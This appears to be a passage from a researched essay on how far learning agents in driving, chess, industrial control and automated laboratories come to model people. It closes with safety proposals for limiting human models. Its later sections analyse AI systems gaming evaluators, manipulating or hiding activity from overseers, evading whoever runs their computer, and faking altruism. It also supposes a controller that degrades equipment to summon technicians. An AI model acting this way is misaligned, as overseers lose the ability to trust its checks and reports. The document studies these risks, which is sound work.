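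Sisask and colleagues' networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less training, so their low benchmark scores don't show that Gigaflow's result was due to chance. But greater scale alone might not teach a network about stop lines. If the crash is avoided whichever car yields, more self-play doesn't reward the network for following the human rule over another.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its researchers trained driving agents for up to 100 billion steps, then tested them with copies of themselves and with rule-based traffic. More training didn't close the gap in performance between the two tests. The researchers recommend varying the reward weights, as Gigaflow does, which exposes an agent to many styles of driving.

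### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data it takes to replace the designers' work on the reward. Their agents got +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. With so simple a reward, they note, an agent might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The researchers trained a small imitation model on recordings of human driving, then trained the agents by self-play with a penalty for differing from that model:

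$$\lambda \sum_a \tau(a)\,\log \frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the imitation model would take action $a$, $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the agent would take it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training averages this over the situations the agent encounters.

The researchers tested the agents in 10,000 scenarios among replayed human drivers:

| Human driving used | Collisions where the agent was at fault |
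|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% |

An imitation system trained on 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. The agents with human data also drove less aggressively than the pure self-play agents. They took an average of 64 steps to finish a scenario, compared with 38 for pure self-play, and 2% of their collisions were above 15 mph, compared with 23%.

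The corridor game suggests why so little data might be enough. Suppose the imitation model keeps right 90% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the sum in the penalty is zero for an agent that does the same, and about 2.5 for one that keeps left 90% of the time. Both agents earn the same reward against copies of themselves, so even a very small $\lambda$ favours keeping right. The human data only has to show the agent which of two equally good ways of avoiding collisions people use.

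This experiment is limited because the replayed drivers don't react to the agent. The starting positions and destinations also came from real traffic, even for the agents listed as using no human driving. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the rate of at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Still, an agent with no data on human behaviour was at fault in only about one scenario in fifty, so most of what it needed was not specific to people.

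*SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger model of human driving for the same purpose. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) deals with a different gap, between exact positions in a simulator and what a camera records. It reports that driving skills learned by self-play transfer to real-world images after light adaptation. That makes self-play more practical for real cars, but doesn't show that the cars would share people's conventions.

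### Chess from a handicap

An ordinary chess engine chooses moves assuming that its opponent will find the best reply. Even so, it nearly always beats people from the normal starting position, so predicting their mistakes could hardly increase its reward.

This changes if the engine starts without its queen, because every move then loses against perfect play. Suppose a quiet move gives the engine a 1% chance of winning against any opponent, while a trap gives it no chance if the opponent finds the right reply. An engine that evaluates moves against the best reply will choose the quiet move. But if a typical club player misses the reply 30% of the time, and the engine wins 80% of those games, the trap gives it a 24% chance.

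The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has networks trained for games they start without a queen or another piece. Such a network does better if it predicts mistakes that an ordinary engine can ignore, so it needs at least a crude model of how its opponent responds. The opponent's strength matters too. The trap is worth only 0.8% against a grandmaster who misses the reply 1% of the time, so the quiet move is better.

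A network could learn to expect mistakes by playing against weakened programs instead of people. But people may not make mistakes in the same positions as a weak program. A person might easily overlook a long bishop retreat that even a poor engine would find. Human games become more useful the more the reward depends on which mistakes people make, and not only on how many.

### When it pays to predict an opponent

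In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) more directly tested the value of predicting an opponent. They had two programs compete for food on a small grid, where each could see only a few squares around itself. They compared two versions of the learning program that had the same design, except that one included a separate network to predict where its opponent was heading.

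On a map with seven scattered pieces of food, the predictions added 0.64 pieces per game when programs could see two squares in each direction, and 0.41 when they could see five. These figures come from the settings where both versions trained well. When Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the predictions after training, the first program's average with the shorter view fell from 3.33 pieces to 2.23, so it had been relying on them.

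The predictions helped much less on a map where the food lay close together, because a learner that lost one piece had another nearby. They also gave almost no benefit against an opponent that raced to the food nearest the learner. Petran and Edelkamp explain that such an opponent's target depends on where the learner is going, which the learner already knows.

Predicting opponents also made the program much more reliable in settings where the ordinary version often trained badly. Part of this advantage remained when the researchers blanked out the predictions, so training with a model of others might help an agent even if it hardly uses that model afterwards.

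The opponents were simple scripts, and the researchers trained each version only three times per setting, so the exact figures may not carry over to people. But the pattern, which also fits chess, is that predicting an opponent is most valuable when the opponent's aims are hidden, when they concern something the agent also wants, and when the agent can't easily succeed without knowing them.

### Which agents need to meet people

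The results depend mainly on whether the agent's interests are opposed to people's, whether partners need a shared convention, and whether typical human errors change the agent's best action.

| Setting | Interests | Shared convention needed? | Do typical errors change the best action? | Can training without people be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess from the normal start | Opposed | No | Hardly ever | Yes |
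| Chess without a queen | Opposed | No | Yes | Partly, with weakened opponents |
| Overcooked | Shared | Yes | Yes | Largely, with varied partners |
| No-press Diplomacy | Mixed | Yes | Probably | Not with self-play alone |
| Driving | Mostly shared | Yes | Yes | In simulation, if designers supply conventions and errors |

Opposed interests protect an agent only when there are two players. In Diplomacy, everyone wants to win, but two players who share a convention can help each other against a third, so an agent can lose because it doesn't understand people.

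An agent trained without people may also learn about them once it meets them. The methods that work best in Overcooked teach an agent to adapt to whoever it is playing with. Such an agent could begin to model a person within minutes of meeting them, without further training, much as Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents picked up a partner's speed within a single episode. Designers who checked the agent for models of people before releasing it might therefore find none.

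## Laboratories, industrial plants and other settings with few people

Agents that drive or cook alongside people eventually have to adapt to them. But in a cooling plant or chemistry laboratory, the water and powders behave the same way whatever anyone believes. An agent that learned mainly in such places might become very capable with only a crude model of humans, or none.

Researchers have already used learning systems in several settings with few people. People still choose the goals, set the limits and can switch the system off, but that doesn't always give the system a reason to predict their behavior.

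### Cooling real buildings

The chiller controller in the earlier examples was invented, but DeepMind and Google have built real ones. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a 2016 system that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres, which staff then carried out. ITWeb described the 2018 version, which controlled the cooling directly while operators supervised it. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*, the improvement grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months.

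This may not have been RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as RL, because Google may have used predictive control, which plans with a model of the plant. The survey does count a later project by DeepMind, Google and Trane, which makes building management systems.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes that project. The controller ran the chillers at a university and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It received 50 sensor readings, such as temperatures and flow rates, and controlled 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in each five-minute step.

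At each step, the controller evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use and whether it would break a limit. The controller discarded the combinations that seemed likely to break a limit and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, but 5% of the time it tried a promising combination with less certain predictions.

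The learned controller and a conventional rule-based one ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues then compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the other building.

It learned all this from experience in the strict sense, on the real plants in buildings full of people, because the researchers had no accurate simulator. They got only about 300 examples a day. The conventional controller had left ten times as much data, but it followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed. Networks trained on those records often ignored the actions. The researchers eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, which had tried a wider range of settings.

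The controller still had little use for a model of people. Occupants affected the demand for cooling, but the controller looked only 15 minutes ahead and the plant measured its own load. A forecast of tomorrow's attendance would have helped mainly in deciding how many chillers to run, since the plant could switch a chiller on or off only once every two hours. That decision made people relevant in the invented example, but here the designers left it to a hand-written rule.

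Operators could override the real controller too. It took charge only after an operator flipped a switch, and both DeepMind and Trane could turn it off if they disliked its recommendations. The plant also returned to the conventional controller automatically if the learned one broke a limit by too much or found no permissible action. But the researchers had excluded the conventional controller's data from training to help the networks learn about pumps. As a result, the networks received almost no information about what happened after an override, which removed most of their opportunity to learn about operators.

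The controller received people's wishes as numerical limits, 59 on its actions and 24 on its sensor readings, many of them meant to keep occupants comfortable and equipment safe. Facility managers had never had to write such limits down. Some of the limits conflicted and left the controller with no allowed action, and others forbade things that the conventional controller did routinely. The researchers and Trane had to work through these cases together. A controller that receives a temperature limit doesn't need to predict whether anyone feels hot. However, Luo and colleagues suggest using direct human feedback to teach future controllers how to behave in new buildings, and an evaluator model would be useful for that.

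### Controlling plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to control TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Each network received measurements from the device and the targets for the experiment, and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Its reward depended on how closely the plasma matched the target position, current and shape.

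The networks trained entirely in a simulator and then ran on the real device without further adjustment. In a basic test, the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm, where a reasonable aim was to stay within 2 cm of the target. Another network held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

The simulator wasn't accurate everywhere, so the researchers varied the properties of the plasma during training and ended any simulated run that entered a region where they knew the physics was poor. They also ended runs that broke safety limits, such as the maximum current in a coil. The simulator's equations and these rules put a great deal of human knowledge about plasma into training, but almost no information about the physicists who wrote them.

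People appear in the experiments themselves at only two points. An operator specifies the targets, and a conventional controller that engineers designed starts the plasma before the network takes over. Since the network receives the targets as inputs, it does not need to predict what the operator wants.

Other groups have extended the method. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) worked on its weaknesses compared with conventional control, including its accuracy and the time needed to learn each new task. They tested the improved controllers on TCV. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports the first use of RL for magnetic control on DIII-D, a mid-size tokamak, where the controllers reached their targets from the first experiment.

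In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (October 2026), Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues listed five tokamaks on which researchers had demonstrated magnetic control with RL. Their company, Next Step Fusion, has trained a single controller for many experiments on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, though so far only in simulation. The controller has to grow a small plasma that touches the wall into one that magnetic fields hold away from the wall. It did this in 86% of 1,024 tests, and in 58% it kept the plasma that way until the end of the 1.2-second run. At the highest currents, only 28% of runs lasted to the end, and the researchers believe some of the targets at those currents are not feasible.

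The controller's short horizon is another reason why people don't matter to it. It acts once a millisecond with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward that arrives $k$ milliseconds later has a weight of

$$0.99^k$$

The weight is about 0.37 after 100 milliseconds and about 0.00004 after a second, so if an operator took a second to react to something the controller did, the consequences would hardly count. With a horizon of a year, the same controller might benefit from predicting which experiments physicists will ask for next.

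Google DeepMind is now working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak called SPARC. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that the company expected to turn SPARC fully on in late 2026 or early 2027. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes plans for millions of virtual experiments before then, and for RL agents that learn to spread the plasma's heat along the wall so it doesn't damage the machine. Such an agent can gain most of its experience before the machine has any operators.

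### Water and balloons

Water systems depend much more on what people do each day. A wastewater station has to pump away all the water that arrives, and more arrives when people shower in the morning. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) combines RL with a separate forecast of the inflow. Its controller learned from a model of the station built from historical records, because it could not make thousands of trial decisions on a running plant.

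*Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) describes a controller for drinking water that uses tank levels, electricity tariffs and demand forecasts to choose pump settings that cut costs without breaking operating limits. The researchers propose introducing the new settings gradually into the operators' existing routine, in case the simulation was wrong. A good controller for either system needs the information in an aggregate model, although the forecast can supply it, and doesn't need to know which individuals are using water.

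When demand isn't part of the problem, a controller doesn't need to model even that. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) trained a controller in simulation to keep the water in a laboratory tank at the right level, then tested it on the real tank. It also applied the method to controlling the acidity of wastewater, where standard control works badly.

In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues used RL to steer balloons for Loon, an Alphabet company that used them to provide internet access in areas with poor connections. The balloons had no engine to push them sideways, but they could rise or sink to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. The controller therefore mainly observed the winds and the balloon's position, and it was rewarded for staying near a chosen place. According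 to Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm learned by experimenting in simulation and then replaced procedures that engineers had written by hand.

The balloons were meant to serve people, but the controller didn't need to model those people because somebody else had chosen where the balloons should be. If Loon had rewarded the controller for the amount of internet traffic the balloons carried, an aggregate model of where and when people go online would have been valuable.

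### The A-Lab

A laboratory offers many more possible actions than the few settings a plant controller chooses among, and the results can be new to science. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, the best-documented automated laboratory for making solid materials. Robotic arms mix powders, heat them in furnaces and put the products in an X-ray machine. Each action is a recipe of ingredients and a temperature, each observation is an X-ray pattern, and the goal is a product that is more than half the intended compound.

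In 17 days the A-Lab tested 353 recipes and made 36 of 57 target compounds, according to the corrected version of the paper. When the first recipes for a target failed, a program worked out which pairs of substances had reacted and proposed recipes that would avoid the unhelpful reactions. It built up a list of 88 such reactions. The lab could use this list to predict the results of some recipes without testing them, which could rule out up to 80% of the remaining recipes for a target.

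The A-Lab learned from experience, but most of its successes came from human data. It made 30 of the 36 compounds using recipes from models trained on 33,343 procedures from 24,304 published papers. It made the other six by learning from its own experiments.

The published procedures also contain some information about chemists. For each target, the A-Lab's first recipe used the ingredients that appeared most often in the literature. Chemists choose ingredients partly because they react well, but presumably also because they are cheap, familiar or already on the shelf. A count of those choices is an aggregate model of chemists, which the A-Lab had before it ran its first experiment.

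People also did much of the work. They chose the 57 targets from 146 candidates, based on which ingredients were readily available. They filled the bottles of powder, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with faults by hand. They also made two more of the targets by regrinding failed samples and heating them to a higher temperature.

The most disputed part was deciding whether an experiment had worked. The paper originally reported 41 new compounds, plus two more made with human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was new. They thought the lab had probably mistaken known materials for new ones in about two thirds of the cases. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in the known materials different elements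 share positions at random. X-ray patterns can often, but not always, distinguish the two.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) said in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and confirmed 36 of the 40 compounds that the lab had reported making. The results for the other four were inconclusive. They removed another compound from the discussion because it had been included in the training data by mistake.

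Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The corrected paper counts a target as made even if some of its elements share positions, but Leeman and colleagues hold that such sharing can mean the material was already known. Chemists could therefore disagree about whether the same powder is a success or a mistake. If an agent were rewarded for making new materials, its reward would depend on that judgement, and a model of the evaluator would help the agent earn it.

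The A-Lab used RL only to train a program that analyses X-ray patterns. The program's objective was to reduce the difference between the measured pattern and a calculated one. Leeman and colleagues single out this kind of automated analysis as unreliable, and note that a good fit doesn't prove the proposed structure is right. So the objective didn't measure what the researchers wanted to know, even though it didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Removing human judgment from a reward makes a model of the evaluator less useful, but the reward can still be wrong.

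### Laboratories that start from language models

Newer projects use even more human data. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where the model designed experiments to make proteins more cheaply. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026 and integrate it with its Gemini models. Two American start-ups, Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, are also combining language models with robotic laboratories. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of Periodic's founders, co-wrote the A-Lab paper.

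The language models in these projects already had information about people before they designed an experiment, so none of the projects can show how much an agent would learn about people from laboratory work alone.

Laboratories start this way because it saves experiments. Suppose an agent trained from scratch has to choose three ingredients from a shelf of 50 and one of ten temperatures. There are 19,600 sets of three ingredients, so there are 196,000 possible recipes. At the A-Lab's rate of about 21 experiments a day, trying them all would take about 26 years. A good learner would need far fewer experiments, but the A-Lab's literature models generated at most five initial recipes for each target, and those were enough for more than half of the targets.

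Human expertise remains useful at the end of the process too. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt re-examined a compound supposedly invented by MatterGen, Microsoft's AI system for designing materials, and found that it was already in MatterGen's training data. Mistakes like this matter more as the number of predictions grows. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in materials discovery, notes that AI has identified millions of stable structures, but researchers had made only several hundred of them by the time of publication.

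### The people who are left

People leave traces in all of these settings, but current systems can ignore most of the traces. That could change if designers gave the systems longer time horizons or different rewards.

| Setting | Traces of people | Useful human model now | With a longer horizon or different reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cooling | Body heat, comfort limits, overrides, maintenance | Aggregate at most | Response, to predict overrides |
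| Plasma control | Choice of targets | None | Aggregate, to prepare for likely requests |
| Water pumping | Daily demand, tariffs | Aggregate | Response, if the agent can ask people to use less |
| Balloons | Choice of location | None | Aggregate, if the reward is internet traffic |
| Automated laboratory | Targets, published recipes, repairs, checks of results | Aggregate, for choosing first recipes | Evaluator, if people's verdicts become the reward |

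A longer planning horizon can give a controller more reason to model the people who maintain its equipment. Luo and colleagues found that chillers lose efficiency over months as dirt and minerals build up, and recover at once when somebody cleans them. To a controller that plans 15 minutes ahead, a cleaning is a sudden change in the equipment. A controller that planned a year ahead could do better by learning the cleaning schedule, which would be an aggregate model. It might also learn that technicians come sooner if it runs one chiller badly enough to attract attention. That would be a response model, and the controller could learn it even if its reward depended only on energy use.

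Repairs could have the same effect in a laboratory. Over a year and a half, about 3.9% of operations across the A-Lab's stations had some kind of fault, and people could fix these by hand. Suppose an agent earns reward for each successful experiment, and a furnace that jams on a Friday evening isn't fixed until Monday. The agent could increase its reward by saving risky experiments for weekdays. If it could also message the technician, it would gain by learning which messages bring the technician in on a Saturday.

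Designers can prevent some of this by ending each task before people have time to react, or by leaving out data from periods when people were in control. But these measures limit what the agent can be good at. For example, an agent that never considers next year's maintenance will be worse at running a plant over many years.

### Could an agent learn general skills there?

Keeping people out of training would be of limited use if it produced only better narrow control systems, such as thermostats. Silver and Sutton give some reason to expect more, citing the hypothesis that pursuing a single reward very effectively might be enough to produce broad intelligence. Even a simple goal can require many skills in a complex environment.

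A laboratory seems complex enough for this to be plausible. An agent rewarded for battery capacity would have to learn which substances react, plan series of experiments, notice when an instrument is faulty and decide when to abandon an idea. These skills would help with many other physical problems, and learning them doesn't obviously require a person. The cooling controller learned something similar on a small scale. One sensor in a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor used to check that the water stayed within its 45°F limit. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F without breaking the limit.

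There are also early signs that these systems can handle a range of tasks within a field. The EAST controller handles a family of experiments, whereas earlier plasma controllers often had one target each, and the A-Lab could reuse what it learned about a reaction whenever the same substances came into contact again. The theorems on world models are consistent with this, because an agent that has to achieve many different goals in an environment needs a more accurate model of it.

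All the systems built so far are narrow, and nothing suggests that the cooling controller, for example, could learn to run a tokamak. Its designers selected 50 useful sensors out of 176, wrote down the limits and tested whether the networks had learned dozens of relationships that experts expected. Luo and colleagues say that wide use would require installing the system in new buildings with less engineering.

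Adishchev and colleagues also had to give the EAST controller a large bonus for moving the plasma off the wall. This transition is risky, and a controller could otherwise earn a decent reward without trying it, by holding a simple plasma steady. With the bonus, the controller stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified, perhaps because this made the transition smoother. If a simple reward doesn't reliably lead an agent to one known manoeuvre, it's optimistic to expect such a reward to lead to general intelligence.

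The hypothesis that a single reward is enough depends on a complex environment. People have made these settings simple by fixing the targets, removing slow decisions and handling faults themselves. If designers gave an agent more of that work, such as ordering its own supplies, arranging its own repairs and arguing for a larger budget, it would probably learn a wider range of skills, but it would also be dealing with suppliers, technicians and managers. Silver and Sutton add that the environments in the hypothesis may include human interaction, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that an agent could become generally intelligent without it.

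Nature is complex in ways that have nothing to do with people. Chemistry, geology and astronomy offer more problems than any agent could exhaust. An agent might become a broadly capable physical scientist and still be unable to negotiate a price or follow a joke. Nobody has demonstrated this, and the leading AI laboratories aren't attempting it, since they start with language models. An agent is much less likely to learn everything people can do from nature alone, because so much of it involves other people.

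### The pace of physical experience

The slowness of experiments is a separate obstacle. At 21 experiments a day, a laboratory like the A-Lab would need about 13,000 years to match AlphaProof's hundred million proofs, and a thousand such laboratories would need 13 years.

This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. An X-ray pattern contains much more information than a verdict that a proof is right or wrong, and the A-Lab could skip many experiments because it could already predict their results. The cooling controller became useful with roughly 10,000 examples a month, but it was learning to adjust a dozen settings, and a general scientist would have far more to learn.

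Slow feedback particularly limits learning about long-term effects. The order in which a plant switches its chillers on and off has effects that last for weeks, so a three-month trial offers only a few chances to learn from it. Luo and colleagues left that decision out. Agents that learn from real plants may therefore keep short horizons, which would give them less use for models of the people around them.

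Simulation removes the delay, as it did for the plasma and balloon controllers, but an agent trained this way can discover only what the simulator gets right. At least three of the A-Lab's 17 failures came from errors in the calculations that had predicted which compounds would be stable. An agent trained on those calculations would have learned to try to make materials that may not exist, and it could have corrected that error only through experiments in a real furnace.

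Silver and Sutton see an advantage in this slowness. A new drug still needs trials that take time, so the need for physical experience may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself. Slow experiments also make human text more attractive. A company that can run only 21 experiments a day has a strong reason to begin with everything chemists have already written, even if its agent also learns about chemists that way.

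## Designing AI to know little about people

Human text saves years of experiments, so developers would have to deliberately choose to build an agent that knows little about people, and that choice would probably slow its learning. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that more safety researchers should work on making such agents practical, though they concede several difficulties.

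### Checking a system that models the checker

Suppose engineers ask a very capable AI system to design the public transport for a new city. They aren't sure the system is safe, so they first run it on invented cities, including some strange ones. The designs look sensible and come with good arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think the engineers should find these results more reassuring if the system has no model of humans.

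Engineers' approval is weaker evidence that a design is good if the system has learned what they like. Suppose, for example, that half of the system's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good designs and 20% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then $0.45/(0.45+0.10)$, or about 82%. If the system has learned what the engineers like, they might approve 80% of its bad designs. The chance then falls to $0.45/(0.45+0.40)$, or about 53%, barely above the 50% chance before review. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

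Leaving out the human model doesn't make the check fully independent. Engineers who find a flaw will change the system and try again, and they will stop when they no longer see the flaw, even if they have only hidden it. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but expect the effect to be weaker. The engineers might try twenty versions, whereas a system with a human model can search for convincing designs every time it runs.

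The argument also counts much more against models of evaluators than against other models of people. A transport system has to forecast how many people commute and how they respond to higher fares, but neither forecast reveals which mistakes the engineers tend to overlook. If the engineers can measure waiting times in an independent traffic simulation, they rely less on their own impressions. The argument is strongest where nobody can measure whether a design is good.

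### Bugs, threats and manipulation

Programmers might implement even a correct theory of safe AI wrongly. If a bug reversed the sign of its objective, a system meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them. A system meant to satisfy people's preferences would instead act against them, and an accurate model of those preferences would make it more effective. A puzzle solver could still do harm by taking resources that people need. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people.

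They make a similar argument about threats. If a system accurately represents what people value and tries to protect it, a blackmailer could threaten to hurt people unless the system hands over money. A blackmailer could also threaten to destroy a puzzle solver's puzzles, but people would lose little if that happened.

However, a system that can't model people also can't detect that a bug is hurting them. A faulty heating controller of this kind would keep overheating a hospital ward until somebody switched it off. Designing AI to know little about people might therefore make the worst outcomes less likely but ordinary accidents longer.

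Kumar and Garrabrant's other concern about bugs is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model could work out which loopholes people will overlook and how to hide its activity from them. Garrabrant told Shah that his main worry was that overseers couldn't tell if such a system was manipulating people, rather than that it would spontaneously start doing so. For example, a system that predicts an engineer will miss a clause in a contract could use that prediction either to highlight the clause or to hide it. Garrabrant thought it would be easier to check that a system isn't modeling people at all.

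But a system may not need to know about humans to work against them. If it can reason about agents in general, it might guess that some agent is running its computer and look for ways to evade that agent. Garrabrant agreed that such reasoning is already worrying, though less so than a model of humans. He wasn't sure that a very powerful system could work without such reasoning.

### Models that might suffer or pursue goals

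A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a simulation *mind crime*. If an assistant chose between a thousand messages by fully simulating a user's reaction to each, it might cause a thousand episodes of distress before sending one. This is a reason to avoid very detailed models of people, but not to avoid forecasts of electricity demand or simple rules about when users answer messages.

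Kumar and Garrabrant also point out that people pursue goals, so a program that predicts them well may develop a part that pursues goals of its own. They think human modelling increases this risk only slightly. This risk seems a weak reason to keep human models out of RL agents, since designers already train those agents to pursue goals.

### Keeping AI to science and engineering

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, such as probes, to check that it isn't modeling anything outside these fields.

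Hubinger doesn't expect narrow training to be enough. In the limit, the best problem solver might still pursue goals that put it in conflict with people. A model that considers only the problems it is given could also create another model that considers the outside world. For example, it might answer a question about chip design with a program that learns from whatever data the engineers give it. Hubinger therefore suggests that developers either prevent the model from running its own goal-directed searches or make sure any such search considers only the immediate step. He hopes both would be easier in a model that doesn't represent people.

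A model could still learn some things about people from the problems it is given. If thousands of exercises concern proteins from the tumours of one species, a capable model could guess that this species wrote them and fears cancer. An agent that ran its own experiments would learn more, because it would observe deliveries, repairs and shutdowns. Developers could hide some of this, for example by restocking the laboratory at random times, but they would have to do so for as long as the agent kept learning.

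Hubinger thinks such a system could still cure major illnesses and bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, by solving problems such as protein folding. But developers couldn't use it for research on making other AI systems safe, which is what some of them most want from their first advanced system. Such research involves thinking about people, and the system's own safety depends on its not doing that. Its discoveries might also make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger suggests directing the system towards technologies that might help with safety, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, but he isn't sure this would work.

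### Growing up in an isolated world

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell (2022) proposes raising agents in simulated worlds he calls simboxes. The agents would be born and die there, usually in a fantasy setting where magic replaces technology, and would have no words for computation or simulation. Human judges would watch them, inspect their thoughts and score their altruism, but the agents would never receive the scores. In one final test, an agent that has gained great power can sacrifice its life to bring everyone else back and empower them, or keep its power permanently at their expense.

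Cannell wants agents to learn what others want and then to want it for them, so they would need good models of their companions' mental states. The simbox hides our world from the agents, including the people who evaluate them. An agent could therefore understand its companions very well without having any model of its evaluators.

Much information about people would leak into these worlds through the way they are written. Cannell expects human authors to design them with help from language models, and he suggests that people might enter as characters to guide the agents' early training. Kumar and Garrabrant also think that training in a virtual world would make an AI less likely to model humans, but they have in mind procedurally generated worlds, which should contain fewer traces of their makers.

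Religion is a particular problem for Cannell's test. An agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a reason to behave well whatever it wants, so the judges learn little from its good behaviour. It would in effect have an evaluator model, even though the evaluator is imaginary. Cannell therefore wants the test's designers to invent religions in which nobody is rewarded for altruism, and admits that human history suggests this will be difficult.

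The judges also influence which designs developers keep. If developers try 1,000 designs and keep the one with the best score, their choice carries at most about 10 bits ($\log_2 1000$) of information about the judges. That is far too little to convey a detailed model of the judges, but it could be enough to favour a design whose agents only appear altruistic.

The isolation is also temporary. Cannell expects that once a design has passed its tests, developers will train one more agent outside the simbox. This agent would learn about real people, so its safety would depend on its altruism rather than its ignorance. An agent that stayed inside would be of limited use. Cannell remarks that a genius such as Einstein, raised in a village around 400 BCE, might at best have become another Plato, and more likely a farmer. If the real world is far more complex than any simulator, as Sutton and Javed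 argued to Sequoia Capital, an agent that leaves the simulation will still have much to learn.

Simboxes may also make mind crime more likely, since they contain societies of agents that might suffer. Cannell suggests avoiding or faking some of the agents' pain and storing them so that someone can revive them later. In 2022, he estimated that storage would cost about $100 a year per agent.

### Hiding information about people

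Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considers keeping AI systems ignorant of humans as a way to make them answer questions honestly. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about a factory, using only cases where they are certain of the answer. In these cases, a lamp on the control panel correctly shows whether a valve is open. The system could learn to report the valve's true position or what a person looking at the panel would say. Both rules give correct answers throughout training, but if the lamp later fails, only the first does.

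A system that already models people well might find the second rule, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy, easier to learn because it can reuse that model. The developers could try to keep it from learning this rule by withholding information about people and the training process. They would train the system on sensor readings and their own answers, without human text.

The control panel would still show the system which facts people find important. The answers would also carry information. For example, 100,000 yes-or-no answers can hold up to 100,000 bits about how people describe the factory. Christiano thinks this would be enough for the system to work out how people understand the world, so the developers can't hide that understanding while training it on answers. If the system then ran the factory, it would also see which of its reports made the staff act.

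Christiano objects more broadly that this is "security through obscurity", since it depends on keeping the same facts hidden from an increasingly capable system. He would much rather find methods that work even if the system has a good model of people, though he might return to hiding information if those methods failed.

It would also be hard to check whether the hiding had worked. Developers could train a second network to extract facts about people from the first, and adjust the first until the second failed. But, as a comment under Christiano's post explains, the second network has to learn what to look for, and training it on questions about people may teach it the answers, so that it no longer needs the first. If the second network gets very little training, the first might still contain facts that it can't extract.

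### What machines and tasks reveal

Kumar and Garrabrant write that one difficulty in avoiding human models is that people leave traces in abstract tasks, such as Sudoku grids. We can see how much a capable system could infer from such traces by imagining an agent that runs a laboratory with cameras and instruments but has never seen a person or read any text.

| What the agent observes | What it could infer | Human model |
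|---|---|---|
| Handles, stairs and the height of the benches | How large people are and how far they can reach | Aggregate |
| Screens that make every colour from red, green and blue light | People's eyes have three kinds of colour sensor | Aggregate |
| Deliveries on five days out of seven | People work to a weekly schedule | Aggregate |
| Shutdowns whenever it uses too much platinum | People react to waste | Response |
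| Years of tasks about storing energy | People want better batteries | Mental-state, but crude |

To make most of these inferences, the agent would have to suspect that somebody uses the laboratory and have an incentive to investigate. An agent rewarded for battery capacity gains nothing by working out why screens use three colours, unless its training rewards it for predicting everything it observes.

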